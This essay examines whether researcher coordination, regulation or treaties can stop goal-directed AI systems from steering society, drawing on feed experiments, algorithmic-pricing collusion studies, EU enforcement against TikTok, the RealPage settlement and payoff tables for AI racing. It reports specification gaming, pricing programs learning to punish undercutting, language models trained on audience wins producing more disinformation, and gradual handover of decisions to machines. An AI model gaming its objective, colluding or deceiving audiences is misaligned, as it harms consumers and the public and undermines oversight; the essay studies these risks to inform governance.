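# Can researchers' coordination or regulation stop machines from steering society in unwanted directions?

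## What has to be prevented, and what prevention requires

AI governance is the study and practice of shaping how people build and use artificial intelligence. Its instruments include laws, professional norms, company policies and international institutions. Dafoe's overview of the field, *AI Governance*, stresses that it "consists of much more than acts of governments". Part of the field deals with machines that pursue goals. Such machines already choose which posts people read and what prices they see, and they have begun to write code and carry out research. Most of these decisions are small, but together they could move a society toward outcomes its members would reject. People have proposed many ways to prevent this, including restraint among researchers, agreements between companies, regulation, liability and treaties. Judging any of these proposals requires a fairly exact idea of what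 it is supposed to prevent.

### Goals and steering

A goal-directed system is a machine that selects actions by how far they advance some objective. Programmers may write the objective into the code, or the machine may acquire it in training. Such a system does not need a mind. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) count an entity as an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing a goal. This description is often useful for a walking robot but rarely for a rock.

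Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, also treat agency as a matter of degree. They list four traits that increase it: the system can reach a goal without being told how, it affects the world with no person in between, it acts as if its purpose were to achieve a quantifiable objective, and its decisions depend on one another over a long period. A search engine has little agency. A program that takes a topic and returns a finished literature review has more, because the user no longer picks the papers. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) links new dangers to the same four traits. A chatbot often does harm through a person who acts on its output, whereas an agent can hack a website by itself.

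Some critics dislike this vocabulary because it seems to excuse the makers from responsibility. Chan and colleagues reply that agency and responsibility are separate, since an employer can be liable for negligent hiring even though the employee did the damage.

An everyday example is a feed that ranks posts by predicted clicks. The system estimates how likely a user is to click on each available post and shows the most likely ones first. It then records what the user did and adjusts its estimates. Clicks are a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what people care about. In an invented example, a typical resident has a 3 per cent chance of clicking on a careful report about the town's budget and a 6 per cent chance of clicking on an angry post about the mayor, so the feed puts the angry post first. Local writers notice which posts get read and write more like them. After a year, residents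 are arguing about the mayor and have mostly forgotten the budget.

Nobody at the company decided on that result, but the system still steered the town, because its choices shifted a collective outcome in a direction set by its objective. If the company had ranked the same posts by some other measure, the outcome would have shifted in a different direction. A feed may also change its readers. Chan and colleagues point out that even a simple predictive algorithm can, depending on how its makers train it, shift users' interests instead of getting better at prediction. Researchers would have to measure how much real feeds do this.

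### Three routes to an unwanted outcome

A system with unintended goals pursues something its makers did not want. In an example from Korinek and Balwit, a developer wants his résumé-screening software to be free of racial bias, so he leaves race out of the data. The software uses names, addresses and schools that correlate with race, and reproduces the bias anyway. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a related failure, specification gaming, in which a system meets the stated objective in an easier way that the user never intended. In such cases the learning algorithm works properly, but somebody has specified the task badly.

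A system with narrow objectives does what its owner wants at other people's expense. In one example, Mark builds a recommendation model to maximize engagement on a social network. He learns that it sharply increases political polarization but changes nothing.

Handover is slower, with competition moving decisions to machines until institutions stop responding to people. Suppose a bank lets a model approve loans in seconds. Its rivals lose customers until they do the same, and the loan officers leave. Some years later, an applicant with a good reason to complain finds nobody at any bank who could have decided otherwise. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) describes the same process for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that perform at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains. The machines may begin as subservient tools,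 but the more decisions they make, the harder they become to replace, even if they stop being subservient.

Korinek and Balwit give two versions of an example in which Mark builds a model that causes harm. The model and the harm are the same in both, but in one version Mark is indifferent and in the other he is dismayed. The two cases need different remedies, and the paper's central distinction explains why. A system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whatever it does to third parties. It has social alignment when its goals are consistent with the broader goals of society, counting the welfare of everyone it affects. The dismayed Mark has a direct alignment problem because he gave the system too narrow a goal. He wants to fix it, so better tools or advice would help him. The indifferent Mark has no direct alignment problem. His system already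 does what he wants, and better engineering would only make it do that more effectively.

Direct and social alignment differ in how they treat externalities, which are effects on people who never agreed to them and receive no compensation. Operators have their own reasons to pursue direct alignment, since a product that doesn't do what they want is a bad product. Korinek and Balwit expect social alignment to be an afterthought by comparison, so they look to outside intervention, such as bans, mandates, taxes, and rights that injured people can enforce in court. They do not want to eliminate every externality, because a system that creates a great deal of value and displaces some jobs may be worth having, as long as the job losses are taken into account.

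Handover fits this scheme less well. Each bank's model follows its bank's instructions, and each loan is lawful. Korinek and Balwit say that a company's AI system can do large damage to competitors and still count as socially aligned, because society permits competition. Their test applies to one system at a time, but handover is a property of many systems together. They suggest that nearly everyone would object to a superhuman system that displaced all human labor and left people without the means to live. The test could therefore, in principle, detect handover at the end of the process, but it is much less likely to do so in the middle, when every step still looks like ordinary business.

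So a laboratory could completely solve the technical problem of making a model obey and still leave two of the three routes open. And a tax on polarizing feeds would do little about a model whose makers cannot tell what goals it has learned.

### Who decides that an outcome is unwanted

People disagree about what makes an outcome "unwanted". Some think an outcome is bad if the people it affects would not endorse it, while others think some outcomes are bad, and some things valuable, whatever anyone thinks of them.

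Korinek and Balwit start from people's preferences and acknowledge that these are hard to combine. Three citizens might disagree about whether a public feed should rank posts by clicks, by date or by an editor's judgment. The first prefers clicks to date and date to editor, the second prefers date to editor and editor to clicks, and the third prefers editor to clicks and clicks to date. By two votes to one, clicks beat date, date beats editor, and editor beats clicks, so majority voting gives a machine no consistent ranking to follow. Condorcet observed this problem in the eighteenth century, and in 1950 Kenneth Arrow proved that, under a few mild conditions, the only method of combining individual rankings that avoids it is to let one person dictate.

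Their solution is to require only partial agreement. People who cannot agree on a full ranking may still agree that A is better than both B and C, without agreeing on how B compares with C. A system is then socially aligned if it never contradicts the part of the ranking that people generally agree on. Human rights work roughly like this, settling a few things firmly and leaving the rest open. But larger groups agree on less, so a standard for all humanity will cover less than one for a town.

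A harder objection to the endorsement standard is that a machine can manufacture endorsement. Residents whose tastes the feed has reshaped may say they are happy with it. In Sotala and Yampolskiy's extreme example, a machine instructed to maximize the satisfaction of people's preferences might alter their brains to make their desires easy to satisfy. Endorsement therefore counts only if it comes from people who know what the system is doing and whose judgment it has not shaped.

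The idea that value does not depend on opinion avoids this trap. It lets us call a future bad even if everyone in it is content. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, imagines such a future in the same survey: a solar system full of minds repeating a single pleasant experience forever. But the idea also allows conclusions that most people will dislike. The survey reports the view of Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, that machines more intelligent than humans in every way would be better occupants of the world, and that it might not matter if they destroyed us. The survey answers that intelligence and value are different things and that such machines might not even be conscious. A regulator who treats value as independent of opinion, however, has to decide whether de Garis is right, and cannot do so by asking the public.

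The two standards require different work from regulators. Endorsement requires a procedure in which regulators publish what a system optimizes, consult the people it affects, keep open the channels through which those people can change their minds, and revisit the decision later. The other standard requires a list of outcomes that stay forbidden even when they are popular, and courts or experts with the authority to enforce it. The choice between the standards hardly matters for the gravest outcomes. Sotala and Yampolskiy use "human values" to mean the basic ones that nearly all humans would agree on, such as that destroying humanity or forcibly reprogramming people's brains would be bad, and they stay neutral about less obvious changes. For outcomes between those extremes and ordinary policy, endorsement seems the safer guide. Korinek and Balwit explain why with the example of a perfect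 altruist who runs an AI system on society's behalf, and who becomes a dictator once society's preferences change or turn out to differ from what the altruist believed.

### Where the concern came from

People worried about the purposes built into machines before most of those machines existed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in organisms and machines, pointed to checkers programs that could learn to beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He then imagined a learning machine in charge of a nuclear arsenal. It would have to learn from war games, because a real nuclear war would probably leave no one alive. If the rules for winning the game did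 not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country.

Wiener also argued that people may be able to understand in principle everything a machine does, but too slowly to act in time. A bottle factory that runs for maximum output can bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. An off switch would not save him, because he would not know in time that he needed to use it.

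The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a danger that doesn't depend on a badly specified machine. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), he argued that unrestrained competition could favor forms of life that are efficient but lack most of what people value, and that only coordination on a very large scale could prevent this. The most extreme form of coordination he had in mind was a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Dafoe takes up the argument under the name "value erosion". When something good trades off against competitive advantage, rivals come under pressure to give it up. Safety is one such good, and he lists privacy, equality and sustainability among others that global economic competition may already be eroding.

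In a survey from the mid-2010s, Sotala and Yampolskiy sort the proposals addressed to society, rather than to engineers, into five groups: do nothing, integrate the machines into legal and economic life, regulate research, merge with the machines, or relinquish AGI research. They rank regulation among the most promising options for the medium term. Proposals for regulation ranged from review boards, like those that oversee medical research, to a treaty under which states would restrict or temporarily prohibit work that a body of experts found worrying. Opponents preferred that governments fund safe designs instead. Sotala and Yampolskiy had low expectations, since mainstream academics did not take the threat seriously at the time and legislation tends to lag behind technology. A later review, *Advanced AI governance*, maps a much more developed field, including the levers available to each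 actor and how others might influence their use.

### Five questions for any mechanism

Dafoe compares controlling AI to the old political problem of controlling armies, corporations and parties. Societies have never solved that problem, and they manage it with a patchwork of arrangements that sometimes fail badly. It would be odd to demand more of AI policy, but we can find most of the weak points in a given arrangement by asking five questions.

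- Whom must the mechanism bind? Sotala and Yampolskiy call it a frequently forgotten point that making only some AGIs safe is not enough.
- Can breaches be seen?
- Does compliance pay, for those who would otherwise gain by cheating?
- Does it act in time? This is Wiener's bottle factory.
- Can its own mistakes be corrected?

A simple example would be a law banning endless scrolling, the design that keeps loading new posts as the user moves down the page.

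The ban has to cover every service that competes for the same attention. If it applies only to the three largest, some of their users will switch to the fourth. A national law can do this fairly well, because companies that want users in the country have to offer the product there. A voluntary pledge would cover only the companies willing to sign it.

A great advantage of this rule is that any user can detect a breach by opening the app and scrolling. A ban on ranking by predicted clicks would address the cause of the trouble more directly, but an inspector would need access to the ranking system to enforce it. Korinek and Balwit note that software can sometimes make misconduct easier to prove, since bias is easier to establish in an algorithm than in the decisions of individual loan officers. That helps only if somebody outside the company can examine the algorithm.

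A company that cares only about money will obey a rule when the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds what it gains by cheating. If a banned feature brings in $10 million and the fine is $40 million, the chance has to be above one in four, which it will be for a breach that anyone can see. Compliance also depends on rivals, because a company that drops the feature alone loses users to those that keep it, and loses far fewer if they all drop it together.

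The ban comes late, because legislatures act after a feature has spread. It also leaves the objective behind the feature in place. The company still profits from engagement, so its engineers will look for another design that holds attention, perhaps autoplaying videos, and the legislature will have to begin again. The lawmakers have made a mistake much like Mark's, because they wanted to reduce harm but reduced a visible proxy for it instead.

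A mistaken ban is at least easy to correct. If it turns out that people liked endless scrolling and suffered little from it, the legislature can repeal the ban or replace it with a tax, which Korinek and Balwit prefer where an activity is excessive but a total ban would go too far. Lawmakers can also compare results with countries that never passed the ban. A rule that needed one authority over the whole world would allow no such comparison. Bostrom, who proposes such an authority as a remedy, concedes in *What is a Singleton?* that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilization goes bad with it, whereas a state that adopts a ruinous system may be overtaken by its competitors.

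## Systems already in use: measuring the harm and changing the objective

In the invented town, a click-ranking feed replaced discussion of the budget with quarrels about the mayor. A skeptic could say that the residents would have quarreled anyway. To show that the feed's objective caused the change, we would have to compare the town with the same town under a different objective. Researchers have made such comparisons for social media feeds, pricing software and language models that write to persuade. Regulators in Europe and the United States have told companies to change some of these systems, and those changes need to be tested in the same way.

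### Testing an objective

To measure the effect of an objective, researchers compare what happens when a system pursues it with what happens when the system pursues something else. The result depends on which alternative they choose as the baseline. For feeds they usually choose reverse-chronological order, which shows the newest posts first from the accounts a user follows. This order isn't neutral, since it favors whoever posts most often, but it is simple and some platforms offer it. Comparing a feed to using no social media at all would instead address whether people should use these services.

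Researchers have to change the ranking's objective and nothing else, which they can do by randomly assigning users to different rankings. Comparing heavy users of a feed with light users would not work, because people who enjoy political fights may seek out a feed that shows them.

They also need a measure of success that is independent of the objective, because a feed that ranks by predicted clicks will beat most rivals on clicks. Economists distinguish between revealed preferences (what people do) and stated preferences (what people say they want). Stated preferences can also be unreliable, since someone may claim to want budget reports because it sounds responsible. But a large gap between the two suggests that the proxy no longer matches what people care about.

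Even a well-run experiment can miss the effect that matters most to a society. Suppose researchers move 1,000 of the town's 100,000 residents to a chronological feed. Local writers still write for the other 99,000, so the 1,000 see much the same angry posts in a different order. Even if the ranking has changed what everybody writes, the experiment would miss it. Detecting such a change would take a comparison between whole towns or countries.

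### Feeds

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited the ranking algorithm on Twitter (now X), which predicted how likely a user was to retweet, reply to or linger on a post. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that hid the page while recording the first ten tweets the algorithm had selected for them. For comparison, the researchers simultaneously collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order.

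The ranking selected tweets that were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations, a unit based on how much the scores normally vary. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. The selected tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, both by 0.24, and readers felt worse about their opponents after reading them, by 0.17.

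Participants said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Overall, they slightly preferred the ranked tweets to the chronological ones, by 0.06, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. So, at least for politics, the objective was keeping people on the site with tweets they said they would rather not see.

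The audit measured reactions to single tweets immediately after participants read them. Its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. The ranking had also partly shaped the chronological baseline, because people follow accounts that the ranking has shown them. This probably made the measured differences too small.

A much larger experiment, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), tested whether such a ranking changes what people believe. The researchers randomly moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months during the 2020 US election campaign. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Users with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less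 uncivil content, but on both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their dislike of the other party did not detectably change.

Academics ran several experiments that year with researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms. In one, Nyhan and colleagues showed some Facebook users about a third fewer posts from like-minded sources, and again found no detectable effect on polarization. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, took the results to show the limits of adjusting feeds to reduce polarization.

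The ranking changed what people saw and how long they stayed, but their attitudes were about the same after three months without it. This is evidence against the simple account in which a feed polarizes the public by promoting anger. Removing a bad objective also does not guarantee a good feed, since the chronological one carried more untrustworthy content.

Defenders of the simple story have three replies. The experiments changed the feeds of individual users, so they could not detect changes in what everyone was writing. Three months may be too short to undo years of use. And in a 2024 comment in *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its algorithm around the election to limit misinformation, so the "normal" feed in the comparison was not the usual one. All three are reasons the experiments could have missed a harm, which is weaker than evidence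 that the harm exists.

PsyPost (2026) describes a 2023 experiment on X in which researchers, working without the company, randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. They suspected that first exposure to an algorithm has a lasting effect, so that switching it off later changes little. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved to the right on several political questions, while people who switched the other way did not move back. A likely reason is that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in the chronological feed too. Dislike of the other party did not change in either direction. The feed seems to have steered opinion without polarizing it, an effect that a regulator who looked only for polarization would have missed.

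Piccardi and colleagues tested the effect of hostile content itself in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). For ten days during the 2024 campaign, their browser extension moved hostile political posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers. This shifted feelings toward the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Together, the studies give good evidence that engagement ranking selects angrier political posts than people ask for, and some evidence that a feed can change opinions over weeks. Nobody has shown that ranking caused the long rise in American polarization.

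### Prices

A pricing program has a narrower objective, its owner's profit, which makes harm easier to define. The fear is that competing firms' programs will learn to keep prices high without anyone telling them to.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this in a simulated market using a standard method called Q-learning. Each firm's program keeps a table with an entry Q(s, p), its current estimate of the long-run profit from charging price p in situation s, where s is the set of prices that all firms charged in the previous round. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another at random. After each round it updates the entry it used:

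new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × (profit this round + δ × best Q in the next situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight it gives to future profit. The last term makes collusion possible, because a program with a high δ can learn that undercutting its rival now leads to low prices in later rounds. A program that maximized only its current profit would undercut whenever doing so raised that profit.

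The researchers measured success with a ratio, (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ), where π is the profit the programs earned, πᴺ the profit under ordinary competition and πᴹ the profit a monopolist would make. If competition yields 10, monopoly yields 20 and the programs earn 18, the ratio is 80 per cent. With two firms, the ratio was typically between 70 and 90 per cent. In the main example, it fell from 85 per cent with two firms to 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

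High prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn how to compete. So the researchers forced one program to cut its price for one round. The other cut its price in response, and both then climbed back toward the old level over several rounds. The programs had learned to punish undercutting, which is how human cartels hold together, although nobody had programmed them to do so and they could not communicate. But learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds in a market that never changed, and a real firm would be unlikely to wait that long while losing money.

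The German gasoline market allowed a test outside the laboratory. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, and Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened to margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs. They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in behavior, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals. A station might also adopt software because its profits are already changing, which would confuse cause and effect, so the researchers used adoption decisions by brands' headquarters, which depend less on conditions at any one station.

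Margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with local competitors. Better demand prediction alone should also have helped stations without competitors, so it probably doesn't explain the rise. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software but rose by 28 per cent when both did, according to the 2020 working-paper version by Assad and colleagues. On a margin of 8 cents a liter, that would be a little over 2 cents. The rise appeared about a year after both had adopted, which is consistent with programs that need time to learn. The evidence is indirect, since nobody looked inside the software, but it matches the simulations closely enough to be worrying.

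### Language models that compete for an audience

A language model can write to win sales, votes or attention, and false statements are one way to win them. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and posts about real news articles. For each item, a model wrote two competing messages. Twenty simulated people, each played by another language model given a biography, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning messages. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

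Another model checked the messages against the original material for false claims and other problems, and people checked its judgments. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem before training and after the second version.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
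| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouragement of harmful behavior in posts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Results got worse in nine of the ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, a pitch for a watch case came to include "soft and flexible silicone material", which the product description never mentioned. The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation from Qwen, but this was from a low starting point, rising from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of posts. Llama's posts became more accurate while winning more attention, so competition doesn't always reward falsehood.

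The baseline is the weak part of this experiment. El and Zou compare the trained models with the same models before training, but additional training can by itself weaken behaviour a model learned earlier. A model trained on randomly chosen messages would have been a better comparison. In Qwen's sales pitches, for example, misrepresentation rose by 57 per cent under the first version of the training. Yet the model won only 50.08 per cent of its contests against the untrained version, so whatever made the pitches less honest did little to improve sales.

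In 925 paired comparisons, people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions 56.2 per cent of the time. This shows that the gain in persuasion carried over to real readers, at least for sales. The comparisons don't measure how often deployed models deceive customers, which would take data from the companies that use them.

### Enforcing the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) places special duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union. Article 34 requires them to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that come from their design, including risks to elections, children and mental health. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. Independent auditors check compliance, and the European Commission can demand internal documents and investigate. If the Commission suspects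 a breach, it issues preliminary findings, and the company can answer them or offer binding commitments. If the final decision is against the company, the Commission can fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

The DSA lets companies choose an objective but makes them responsible for finding out what effects it has. Regulators can therefore pursue the next harmful feature without a new law, which they could not do under the imagined ban on endless scrolling, but every case involves a dispute over evidence.

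The European Commission opened an investigation into TikTok in February 2024. In preliminary findings two years later, it objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalized feed, and considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss (European Commission, 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

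In November 2026 the Commission turned to the objective of TikTok's algorithm. It found that the algorithm gave more weight to viewing time than to a user's explicit request to see less of something, according to *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* (Society for Computers & Law). Someone who kept watching videos about weight loss would get more of them, even after pressing "not interested". The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal and test the algorithm regularly. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that EU officials believed no regulator had taken such action before. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) notes that the findings also have implications for other large platforms with similar feeds.

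Companies have changed some of their conduct. In August 2024 TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw from the EU a program that rewarded people with points for watching videos. In December 2025 it accepted commitments on advertising transparency. But the main features remained in dispute. In September 2026, two months after similar findings against Facebook and Instagram, a Commission spokesperson said that neither Meta nor TikTok had offered anything good enough to close the cases, as Eunews (2026) reported. By early November the Commission had accused TikTok of five breaches but had not fined it.

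The fine could be about $11 billion. That is 6 per cent of $186 billion, the upper end of the revenue that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, hoped for in 2025, according to a report cited by Stokel-Walker. But the longer a case takes, the more profit the company can make before it pays. The Commission's spokesperson defended its speed by pointing to an American case against Meta that had taken three years. That is a fair comparison between regulators, but it does little for a user who was thirteen when the investigation began.

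There is even less evidence on outcomes. A proper evaluation would compare children's sleep and wellbeing after a design change with those of similar children whose app stayed the same. The Commission complained that TikTok's own risk assessment had disregarded how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it, which are among the figures needed to judge whether a design change works.

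### Rent-setting software and state laws

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The software based its recommendations in part on private information that competing landlords supplied about their leases and occupancy. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice and eight states sued RealPage, alleging that landlords were using the software to coordinate rents instead of competing.

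The shared data were central to the case. US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors, but it generally doesn't forbid firms from watching each other's prices and separately deciding not to undercut them. The programs in Calvano's simulations shared only public prices, so their owners might well have broken no law.

The Department of Justice announced a settlement with RealPage in November 2025. RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' nonpublic data when its software calculates rents, and to train its models on nonpublic data only if the data is at least 12 months old. It also agreed to change features that had discouraged landlords from lowering rents and to accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing, and tenants pursued damages in separate lawsuits.

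States went further. In October 2025, New York banned landlords from setting rents with software that pools data from several owners. RealPage sued the next month, arguing that the ban covers advice based on public data and violates free speech. California amended its antitrust law, effective January 2026, to cover "common pricing algorithms" in any industry, meaning methods that two or more firms use and that draw on competitors' data. Companies may not use one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coerce others into following its recommendations. Another New York law requires companies to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price, but it doesn't limit the price itself.

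The settlement and the laws change what companies may do, but they may or may not remove the effect of pricing algorithms on rents. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that the algorithms cost tenants in buildings that used them an average of $70 a month. Defenders of the software can cite *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, in which Calder-Wang and Kim found that landlords who used it raised rents faster in good times but also lowered them faster in bad times. This is consistent with the software partly helping landlords follow the market. A good evaluation would compare rents in buildings that used the software with rents in similar buildings that did not, before and after the settlement and laws took effect. Falling rents alone would not show that the changes worked, because new construction also lowers rents.

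Neither the settlement nor California's definition clearly covers two firms that each write their own program and let it learn from public prices. German gas stations must report their prices in real time to a public database, so a ban on nonpublic data would barely have affected the market where Assad and colleagues found higher margins. Lawmakers could restrict how quickly programs may react to rivals, but this could also slow honest price cuts. They could also forbid strategies that punish price cuts, but enforcing that rule would require testing each program much as Calvano and colleagues did.

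### Why the cures are hard to test and easy to evade

Usually only the company can run the decisive experiment, which is to change the objective for a random tenth of its users, or for a whole country, and track the effects for a year. Platforms routinely run such tests for commercial reasons. Outside researchers either need the company's cooperation, as in the 2020 election studies, or use browser extensions, as Milli and colleagues did. Extensions can alter websites but generally not phone apps, where most people watch TikTok.

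Article 40 of the DSA lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks, under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025. Platforms have resisted earlier forms of access. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission adopted preliminary findings against TikTok that same month over access to public data. In December, it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Records of past behavior can't replace an experiment, so the most valuable records would be the results of the companies' own randomized tests. A regulator could also require a platform to run a new test, let independent researchers choose what to measure, and publish the result whatever it is.

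Companies can also replace a banned proxy with a similar one. If TikTok stopped using viewing time, its algorithm could learn almost the same thing from replays, comments and shares, much as the résumé software reconstructed race from names and addresses. Regulation can instead target the result. Article 35 requires a company to take effective measures, so switching to a new signal that left the rabbit holes in place would not comply. But a regulator can prove the change was ineffective only by measuring the rabbit holes before and after, which again requires access to the data.

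Finally, users may prefer the harmful design. The DSA requires platforms to offer a feed without personalization, but only 0.2 per cent of TikTok's users choose it, according to an official quoted in the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság (*Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok*, 2026). Some of the others may not know the option exists, and people tend to keep default settings. Even so, a regulator who removed personalization entirely would take away something many people like.

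Ranking by stated preferences is a less drastic remedy because it keeps the feed personal. Milli and colleagues simulated it by selecting, from the roughly twenty tweets each participant had rated, the ten that person most wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common, so the feed also became more one-sided. Breaking ties in favor of less hostile tweets reduced hostility sharply without making the feed more one-sided. These results are encouraging, but the simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a platform would have to test the approach at full scale.

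Stated preferences also depend on what everyone else is doing. Bursztyn and colleagues, in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok for four weeks while other students stayed. The average answer was about $59. But the students would have paid about $28 on average for everyone at their university, themselves included, to leave together. Many of them were using a product they wished did not exist, because being the only one without it was worse. Better controls in the app cannot give these students what they want, because each control changes only one person's feed.

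## Why developers who see the danger still go ahead

The students who wanted everyone to leave TikTok together could not bring this about by leaving one at a time, and the heads of some AI companies describe their position in much the same way. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but called it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange and examines why coordination is so hard.

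Once a pause began, some developers might keep to it for as long as their rivals did, while others might use it to get ahead. Both kinds could honestly say beforehand that they wanted a pause, but holding each to it would take a different mechanism.

### Two payoff tables

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, bases both cases on one story. Two players each decide whether to build a powerful system. Building reduces a player's payoff by 1. A player who builds alone also takes everything the other has, which is worth 10. In each cell below, the row player's payoff comes first.

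| | Other holds back | Other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| Build | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

The two developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by building, whatever the other does. If the other holds back, building yields 9 rather than 0, and if the other builds, it yields −1 rather than −10. So both build and end up with −1, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if neither built.

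Now suppose that if one or both players build, there is a 50 per cent chance of a disaster in which both lose everything they have. A player who builds alone is equally likely to gain 9 or lose 11, an average of −1.

| | Other holds back | Other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| Build | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. Each player does best by copying the other. If both hold back, neither has a reason to change.

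In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back means little because a player gains 9 units by breaking it. A penalty removes that incentive only if it is more than 9 units, or more than 18 if the chance of getting caught is one in two. In the assurance game, neither player wants to break a joint agreement, so each needs only good reason to believe that the other will keep it. But with these numbers, a player should hold back only if it is more than 80 per cent sure of the other, because it loses 4 units if it trusts wrongly (−10 rather than −6) and only 1 if it distrusts wrongly.

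With Grace's payoffs, developers face a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of disaster is below 45 per cent and an assurance game if it is between 45 and 90 per cent. Above 90 per cent, a sensible developer would not build even if the other did.

### What makes cooperation easier

Three researchers then at OpenAI put the choice in general form. According to Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a company that expects its rival to cooperate with probability p should cooperate when

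p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Here a is its payoff if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone and d if both defect. To cooperate means to keep up an acceptable level of investment in safety. The companies can go on competing over everything else. Five factors make the condition easier to meet:

- High trust: p is larger.
- Shared upside: a is higher, for instance because customers pay more for safe products.
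- Low exposure: b is less bad, so a company that is careful alone does not lose its business.
- Low advantage: c is lower, for instance because of fines or liability.
- Shared downside: d is lower, so a race in which everyone cuts corners is visibly bad for all of them.

In the assurance table above, moving any one of the four payoffs 3 units in the right direction reduces the confidence a player needs from 80 to 50 per cent. The same change makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, because building is still the better choice in every case. More generally, Askell and colleagues point out that whatever solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt, but the reverse is often not true.

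Developers who compete again with every new generation of models can also reward restraint and retaliate against cheating, which makes a prisoner's dilemma more like an assurance game. A sudden leap in capability would weaken this effect, since the loser might never get a chance to respond.

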